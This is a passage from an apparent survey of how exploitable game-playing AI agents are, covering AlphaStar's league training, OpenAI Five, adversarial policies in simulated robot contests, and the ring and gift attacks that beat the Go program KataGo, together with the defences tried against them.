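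An accident also showed that the model could still improve. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member set 128 of the model's learned parameters to zero, and the altered policy won about 55% of its games against the original. The researchers think training had missed this improvement because it hardly changed the total of the intermediate rewards for gold, kills and towers, even though it won more games.

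How well a policy learned to handle part of the game may also have depended on when it first encountered it. Rerun got worse when it started using Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can pick up. OpenAI Five had not had this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect that this was because OpenAI Five encountered the item only after each hero was already training for the whole team's reward.

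Rerun's 98% win rate also gives a lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the bound is 0.96 per game, so by the formal measure OpenAI Five was almost as exploitable as possible. But Rerun did not train against OpenAI Five or look for its weaknesses, and probably won by playing better in general. The Arena streak is better evidence of a specific gap, because the team that achieved it avoided the fights in which the bots were strongest. Rerun's wins don't show that it had closed this gap, because it had learned by playing copies of itself with the same scripts, and OpenAI Five would not have tested it by split-pushing.

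## StarCraft II: AlphaStar and training against exploiters

OpenAI Five was vulnerable to split-pushing, which its self-play opponents seldom tried. DeepMind addressed this problem directly in StarCraft II by training AlphaStar with additional agents whose only goal was to find strategies that beat the main agents. AlphaStar is therefore a test of whether training against exploiters produces a policy that is hard to exploit.

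StarCraft II is a real-time war game that people usually play one against one. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Players use workers to gather resources, spend the resources on buildings, and use the buildings to produce an army. A player loses when all of their buildings are destroyed. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must send units out to scout. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly $10^{26}$ possibilities for each.

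### Why one strategy is not enough

DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Void Rays beat Immortals because they fly and Immortals cannot shoot at flying units. Stalkers can shoot upward and beat Void Rays. Immortals are heavily armed against ground units and beat Stalkers.

Players choose among these units early, through their *build order*, the order in which they construct buildings and train units. Void Rays and Immortals require different expensive buildings, so a player who guesses wrong needs time and resources to switch. Anyone who always follows the same build order will lose to an opponent who knows it. Strong players vary their openings, scout the enemy base and change their plans to suit what they find. StarCraft II therefore tests adaptation within a match more directly than rock-paper-scissors does, because a player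 can spend resources to see what the opponent has chosen.

Plain self-play works badly in such a game. According to DeepMind, the learner concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. It then plays the others poorly, which makes them look worse than they are, so it abandons them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) gives the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, even if aircraft would be the better choice when used well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to discover that aircraft are better.

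### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

DeepMind addressed this by starting from human play. AlphaStar's network first learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22% of the rankings. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. During this imitation training, the network also received a summary of each human player's strategy, called $z$, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player built and everything the player made during the game. This let the network learn many strategies and play a particular one when given the matching $z$.

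Reinforcement learning began from this imitation policy. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting. The method is model-free. Like PPO, it is also *actor-critic*, meaning it trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). Unlike PPO, AlphaStar also learned from games played by slightly older versions of the policy, which required several corrections.

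One of these corrections, the *upgoing policy update*, deals with good moves followed by blunders. It replaces the ordinary return with

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the next action was at least as good as the policy's usual play, the update continues to use the actual outcome. If it was worse, the update uses the critic's estimate of the position instead, so a good attack still gets credit when the agent loses its advantage through later mistakes. In tests against fixed opponents, this raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.

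Human data guided AlphaStar's learning throughout training. A regularisation term penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. In some games, the main agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy $z$ taken from a human game. AlphaStar therefore does not test learning from scratch, and its variety of strategies comes partly from human play.

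Vinyals and colleagues measured how much this mattered in *ablations*, experiments that remove one component of a system at a time. They ran these on one map, with Protoss on both sides, for $10^{10}$ steps, roughly a twentieth of the full training. The scores are Elo ratings on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
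| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies $z$ as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up far below the easiest bot in the comparison. When it used human data only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points. It gained much more when training also kept it close to human play during reinforcement learning. A longer run without human data might have done much better, but nobody reported one. OpenAI Five learned without imitating people, although its intermediate rewards gave it help that AlphaStar lacked.

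### The league

DeepMind trained 12 agents at the same time for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies of them, which it called players. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players. For each race there were four learning agents of three types:

- One *main agent*, the policy DeepMind wanted to produce, trained against the whole league. About 35% of its games were self-play, 50% were against past players of every type, and 15% were against past main exploiters and older main players it could no longer beat.
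- One *main exploiter* trained to beat the current main agents. DeepMind added a copy to the league once it beat all three of them in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. The exploiter then returned to the imitation policy and had to find a weakness again.
- Two *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. They sometimes returned to the imitation policy too.

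The league chooses opponents differently from fictitious play and PSRO. Suppose agent $A$ can face any frozen player $B$ in a set $\mathcal{C}$. AlphaStar's *prioritised fictitious self-play* picks $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

The usual choice is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours the opponents that $A$ loses to and drops those it always beats. An alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents near $A$'s own level. With three opponents and $p = 2$, the rules divide the games as follows:

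| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Fictitious play | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 19.9% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 79.8% | 35.8% |

The hard rule pushes the agent to improve its worst result rather than its average. An exploiter's strategy may be only one among hundreds in the league, so a learner that weighted them all equally could ignore it. The second rule lets main exploiters that win fewer than 20% of their games practise on older, weaker main players, so that they win some games. The trained exploiter in chess may have failed because it never won.

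The league contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beat the next in at least 70% of games. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. New main agents mostly beat old ones, so the main line of training was not cyclical.

### Average strength and worst results

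The ablations also tested ways of choosing opponents. Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and its win rate against whichever of its own past versions gave it the most trouble, averaged over the training:

| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
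| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play was rated only 21 points below the mixture, but it typically failed to win half of its games against at least one of its past versions. The mixture won 71% of its games against even its most difficult past version. Fictitious play forgot little but was rated nearly 400 points below the mixture. An agent's rating was therefore not a reliable indicator of its robustness against past versions.

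Adding exploiters to the league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The same additions improved the league's performance against other leagues, measured with both sides using their best mixture of players, from 6% to 35% and then 62%. This gain is harder to interpret because a league can include its exploiters in the mixture, but DeepMind sent a single main agent to play against people. Vinyals and colleagues did not report how exploiters changed the main agent's worst result.

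DeepMind tested AlphaStar's main agents against 17 strategies from outside the league, including a *cannon rush*, in which a player secretly builds gun towers beside the enemy's base in the opening minutes. The share of these strategies that the main agents could beat rose steadily during training. This is only limited transfer, because the opponents were trained with the same method and human data.

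### The matches of January 2019

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. Both sides played Protoss on the same map in every game. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg.

The professionals had little chance to learn a weakness and use it again, because they faced a different agent in each game. According to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the agents were drawn without replacement from the least exploitable mixture in the league. The play was also unfamiliar, and experts too can do badly against an opponent from outside their usual competition. A user in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) reported that MaNa felt safe behind a ramp in the first game because no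 professional would attack up it, but AlphaStar did. MaNa told DeepMind afterwards that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing human mistakes.

MaNa won an eleventh game, played live during the announcement, against a new agent that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The agent built a large army of Stalkers. MaNa scouted it and built Immortals, which DeepMind gives as an example of a unit that beats Stalkers. He also kept flying a Warp Prism, a transport ship carrying a few units, to the agent's base. Another user in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that AlphaStar responded to the ship in exactly the same way each time, which MaNa exploited. A third reported that MaNa said this manoeuvre did not win him the game.

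Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considered three explanations for the loss: the agent had trouble with the camera, it had trained for too little time, or all the agents had such weaknesses and MaNa needed several games to find one. He thought the first two mattered most. The new agent had trained for only seven days, and agents with that much training had lost 94% of their league games against the ones that beat MaNa. But he could not rule out the third. Repeating a failed response to the same threat is a strategic weakness that trouble with the camera doesn't obviously explain.

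### Speed, precision and the camera

DeepMind concluded in January that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or a better view. Its agents averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average.

Critics replied that averages hide how fast AlphaStar acted during fights. Aleksi Pietikäinen's analysis, summarised in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, found that AlphaStar sometimes exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds and 1,500 for a fraction of a second. According to Boing Boing, he explained the loose limits by saying that AlphaStar had learned from recorded human games to click many times when once would do, so a tighter cap would have left it with too few useful actions. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes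 faster than those of both professionals, and that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's average.

Korzekwa examined what the players were doing at their fastest moments. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 recorded games between professionals, five-second peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. In the games against MaNa, AlphaStar went above 400 fourteen times and above 500 six times, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, although he had trouble separating combat commands from other actions and did not consider the question settled.

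The original agents also had the advantage of not needing to move a camera. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, explained in Synced (2019) that they received everything a human could see by moving the camera, so they could control fights in several places without spending actions on looking around. DeepMind argued that this hardly mattered because an agent that did have to move the camera reached almost the same rating in its internal league. That agent's rating, above 7,000, was higher than DeepMind's estimate for MaNa, but MaNa beat it. Games between agents were evidently an unreliable guide to results against people.

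DeepMind changed the conditions for its next test in consultation with TLO. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, counting camera movements. During ladder games as Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute against its opponents' 165, but its 99.9th percentile was 503, compared with 739 for people. It reacted after about 110 milliseconds plus a delay that it set itself, which averaged 370 milliseconds. It still had some advantages, such as receiving exact figures that people have to infer, including the time until an enemy could attack again. TLO, who was also a co-author of the paper, judged its control excellent but not superhuman.

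An ablation provides better evidence on speed than any of these comparisons. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different action limits:

| Action limit compared with the final AlphaStar | Elo |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the number of actions lowered AlphaStar's score by only four points, so its strength against other agents did not depend on using the full speed allowed by the final rules. Removing the limit made the agent worse. The researchers suggested that a faster agent refines its unit control instead of learning varied strategies. Mechanical skill may therefore interfere with learning strategy during training, as well as hide a lack of strategic skill during play. However, the experiment did not vary precision or include human opponents.

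### The anonymous ladder test

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in Battle.net, the game's official online ranking system, on the European server. Players could opt in to the experiment, but they did not know which opponent was AlphaStar. The final version played 90 games:

| Race | Rating | Wins in 30 games | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% |
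| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the top league, and placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. The policy trained only by imitation had ranked above 84%. TLO's own account was rated about 6,336, so the Protoss agent was close to the level of a working professional, even though it now had to use a camera and act under a much tighter action limit. This is strong evidence that the January results did not depend on superhuman speed alone.

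The test measured transfer to human opponents but not to new maps. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar or test it on the new maps, and used only the four maps kept from the old set. Vinyals and colleagues state that anonymous games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly. Opponents who do not know they are playing a program have no reason to look for a program's weaknesses.

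Even so, in games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it trap itself behind its own buildings, crowd its army into a dangerous passage, and stick with failing tactics. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that Grandmaster players in DeepMind's published recordings easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They attribute these losses to poor scouting, since AlphaStar seldom checked what its opponent was building and so discovered the cannons too late.

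The cannon rush is a well-known trick, and it appeared in the losses even though DeepMind had included one among its 17 outside strategies. Good results against a trained agent's version of a strategy therefore did not guarantee good results against a person's. As in the Arena games against OpenAI Five, an ordinary plan exposed the weakness.

The professional player MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses in the final system. At the BlizzCon convention in November 2019, AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the world's best players, by four games to one with both sides playing Zerg, according to posts by TLO relayed in a forum thread started by franzji (2019). One user in the thread objected that Serral had played without his own equipment or key settings. The match-up also suited AlphaStar, because although Zerg was its weakest race overall, it had won five of six ladder games as Zerg against other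 Zerg players. Another user, who had watched the published games, complained that AlphaStar kept walking into the same trap.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues at Tencent saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, but they argued that a strong main agent makes weaknesses harder to find by unguided search, so exploiters can fail while weaknesses remain. The losses to cannon rushes support their explanation.

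Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gives some exploiters specific human strategies to learn. It tracks how often the main agent wins with each strategy $z$ and how accurately the agent carries it out. One group of exploiters starts from the current main agent and improves a strategy that already works well. Another starts from the imitation policy and learns a strategy the main agent has hardly explored.

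ROA-Star also trains its agents to work out what the opponent is doing. A separate network, trained on human games, predicts the enemy's hidden buildings, units and research from what the agent has seen. The agent uses a summary of this prediction to choose its actions. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward if the prediction has become more accurate, so it learns to scout when and where scouting is most informative.

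After ten days of training on equal hardware, Huang and colleagues played the main agent from each league against all the saved players from both leagues:

| Measure | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against one opponent. This is the clearest evidence in the StarCraft work that an agent can be strong on average and still easy to exploit. However, the rebuilt version had far less computing power than DeepMind's, and the opponents that beat it most often may have come from the league designed to improve on it, so the original AlphaStar may have been much harder to exploit than this result suggests.

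Predicting the opponent's strategy also helped the agent adapt within a match. In a separate five-day experiment, an agent without this ability won 22% of its games against an army of Stalkers that could teleport short distances, while an agent with it won 52%. Against three other strategies, the predicting agent gained 6 to 10 percentage points. It changed its first important building to suit the opponent, whereas the standard agent did much the same thing every time. Training against a league of varied opponents for the same length of time had evidently not been enough for the standard agent to learn this response.

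### Repeated games against professionals

After 50 days of training, the final ROA-Star faced a harder human test than AlphaStar had. Three professionals each played it 20 times on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different strategies and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It also won a shorter match 3–2 against herO, who was then ranked second among Protoss professionals.

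ROA-Star led all three of the long matches at first, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. The researchers concluded that nobody had found a strategy that could beat it consistently, because it finished every match at least level. But Jieshi and MacSed started behind and finished level, so they must have won more than half of their later games. Twenty games are too few to tell whether their advantage would have kept growing. The decline was still much milder than a sudden collapse. Anonymous ladder games cannot provide this kind of result.

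Other later agents show how much the league method depends on scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league kept improving but had limited strength and little strategic variety. Its developers responded by giving exploiters more varied human games to start from. StarCraft Commander matched professionals in 2021, but Huang and colleagues note that it had no action limit and acted much faster than people. *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a 2023 DeepMind benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded games, measures robustness by each agent's worst result against a set of reference agents. It treats this as a counterpart of exploitability, but the two would match only if the reference set contained every possible strategy.

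More recent work tries to add adaptation from outside the trained policy. In *TacticCraft*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) froze an existing StarCraft II policy called DI-Star and added small trainable modules that make it more aggressive, quicker to expand or more likely to pursue certain technologies. The modified agent stayed competitive, so the frozen network could support several styles of play, although a person had to choose among them. Other researchers use language models to make the strategic decisions. In one game described in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), such an agent scouted its opponent, found a weakness and built its attack around it. AlphaStar lacked this behaviour, but the language-model agents play at a much lower level. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests its agent against the game's built-in bots, mainly at difficulty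 levels 5 and 6, whereas AlphaStar's imitation policy beat the elite bot in about 95% of games before any reinforcement learning.

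## Go: weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

The professionals who found weaknesses in AlphaStar and ROA-Star were excellent players, so they may have won partly by playing better. A policy can also lose to an opponent that plays badly. Researchers first showed this in simulated sports and then in Go, where the losing programs were far stronger than any human.

### Simulated sports

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained for contests between two simulated robots. In one contest, a human-shaped runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. In others, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, or two robots wrestle until one falls. The policies had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

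The researchers froze one policy, the *victim*, and used PPO to train an exploiter against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. They rewarded the exploiter only for winning. An exploiter that wins by causing its victim to make mistakes, without playing well itself, is called an *adversarial policy*.

The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversarial blocker collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over before the two touched.

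To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fed the runner a fixed, typical position for the blocker in place of the real one:

| Blocker | Blocker's wins against a runner that sees it | Blocker's wins against a runner that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

Without this information, the runner did worse against a normal blocker, but against the adversarial blocker it went from losing most of its games to winning almost all of them. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner saw.

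The adversary succeeded because it had found particular positions that disrupted the runner, not just because its behaviour was unusual. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in the same contest. The attack worked less well in wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the adversary, which knelt in the middle of the ring. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

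Gleave and colleagues then continued the runner's training against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, winning at least as often as the first adversary had. This is a more ordinary way to win, so the extra training may have removed one kind of weakness.

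These victims were below human level, so they may have been fragile simply because they weren't very good. Go provides a way to check.

### KataGo and its search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A group with no liberties is captured and removed. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board and speed hardly matters, so neither hidden information nor mechanical skill can explain the programs' losses to weak opponents.

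KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers attacked it. It is not model-free. Like AlphaZero, it knows the rules and uses them to look ahead, both in training and in play. Its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

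$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimate of the positions already examined after move $c$, and $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the probability the network gave that move. $S$ is the number of positions examined from this point in the tree, $S(c)$ is the number examined after move $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that makes the search try likely moves first and return to neglected ones later. With $\alpha = 1$, an unexamined move with a probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.1 once the search has examined about 100 positions, and a bonus of 1 after about 10,000. The unit of search is the *visit*, and the number of visits is roughly the number of positions the program adds to the tree for each move.

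The search therefore depends on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network evaluates a position incorrectly, the search corrects the error only when it goes deep enough to reach positions the network evaluates correctly.

KataGo's network without search is a closer comparison to OpenAI Five or AlphaStar than KataGo with search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits per move. But the network was not trained by model-free learning, because it was trained to predict the moves that search would choose. If anything, this should have made its play sounder than that of a policy trained without search.

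### Two ways to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. They trained a much smaller attacker network from random settings, first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions that searched more and more. This gradual increase in difficulty gave the attacker some wins to learn from, which Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter may have lacked.

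The attacker also searched ahead, using its own network on its own turns in the search tree and picking moves from KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. It therefore looked for lines of play that KataGo would allow, including ones that any sensible player would stop.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and it was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules in these games gave KataGo no points for an area that still had enemy stones in it. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. KataGo passed when it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points.

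This was more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under these rules and was configured to use them. But the weakness was shallow. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a second attacker, which wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. It also beat the original, unpatched version:

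| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used 600 visits.

Training the attacker took 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo, and an earlier version that had used 7.6% won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Much of the attacker's compute went to running KataGo's own search during training. The attacker played about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

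If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the result at 4,096 visits gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability of about 0.95 per game, close to the maximum of 1. As in chess, this number means little by itself, and the attacker's poor play is more informative. An author who was a Go novice beat the attacker with both colours. The attacker ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public server where it played more than 2,300 games. Amateurs can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

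Unlike OpenAI's Rerun, which probably beat OpenAI Five by playing better, the Go attacker depends on a specific error.

### What goes wrong on the board

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker played White against KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits. White's opening moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would have agreed.

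On move 20, White began building a small square group in one corner. By ordinary standards the group was dead, so Black could capture it whenever necessary. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and let Black dominate the centre. KataGo, playing Black, surrounded the small group with stones that joined into a closed loop.

From move 74, White slowly built a second wall around the loop. KataGo's loop now had White stones both inside and outside it, and it was running out of liberties. KataGo could have saved it at any time during the next hundred moves, for example by capturing the small group inside, but it kept playing elsewhere. After White's move 189, KataGo could no longer save the loop.

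According to Wang and colleagues, even a player with a few months' experience might have found a saving move. In typical games against this attacker, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop back and connect to themselves. In an experiment that supports this, Wang and colleagues took positions with a complete ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. This barely affected the score and did not change the best move or the safety of any group. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently. The two positions produced similar activity in the network up to layer 25, then very different activity in a few parts of layer 26.

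The network had apparently learned a way of checking whether a group is safe that works for nearly all shapes but fails for rings. This doesn't quite fit any of Shah's explanations for OpenAI Five's success. Games of Go soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so KataGo can't be relying on memorised games alone, and it can't win through fine control. It generalises very well across normal positions but fails abruptly, as Shah's memorisation account would predict, when an opponent creates a kind of position that was rare in training.

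### Other programs and human attackers

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and its search modelled every opponent as KataGo. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player of beginner strength should not win any games against such programs.

People could apply the attack more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then carried it out without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent practically every time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack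 against several programs.

The weakness is therefore a pattern that a person can understand and use, and it isn't limited to one network. It also differs from the weaknesses people found in OpenAI Five, which took very strong players following a standard plan to exploit. A person needs some skill to play the ring attack, but the trained attacker wins with very little general ability.

### Whether more search helps

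The attacker's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but this doesn't prove that search makes KataGo better at judging rings. KataGo with more search might simply build fewer of them, or the attacker might do worse because its model of KataGo leaves out the search. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues collected ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more time on those positions:

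| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search helps KataGo detect the danger, but the attacker can respond by setting deeper traps. When the fully trained attacker beat KataGo playing with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. When an earlier attacker won against a lower level of search, the average was 6.4 moves. Looking two moves further ahead can require much more search, because each move multiplies the number of continuations.

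The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount removes the weakness.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove this weakness through training. They attacked each defended program with a newly trained attacker. This is the important test because a program that resists an old attack may have learned to counter only that attack.

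The first defence was already part of KataGo's development. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-picked positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning when KataGo used search. But after more training, the attacker won again with a slightly different kind of ring.

Attackers also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and seems to play as though it could take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a dead enemy group comes back to life and KataGo loses. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman level,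 but it worked less well against deeper search.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had practised against, usually in more than 95% of games, but it still lost a few to an opponent that plays Go very badly.

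After the ninth round, the next attacker again beat the final version in most games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, with no access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much compute as the defended program. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training gave some protection.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to learn a local test of safety that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the new program without training against it, and a retrained attacker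 won 78% even when the program used 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only cause.

The longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), lists win rates and compute. The last column compares all the compute used for the attacker, including its earlier training, with the compute used for the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Relative training cost |
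|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
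| After nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The original attack's compute is given here as 10% of KataGo's training compute rather than 14% because this version of the paper uses a higher estimate for KataGo's training. The 467% figure makes attacking the transformer look harder than it was, because the transformer had relatively little training and most of the attacker's compute went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 410 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

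The original, undefended KataGo also won 66% of its games against the version with the nine-round defence when both used 4,096 visits. The defence may therefore have added some of its extra safety by weakening KataGo's normal play.

The repeated training also shows that a program can be vulnerable even when an attack on it fails. The attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo did poorly, but the final attacker beat all three versions, even with deep search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

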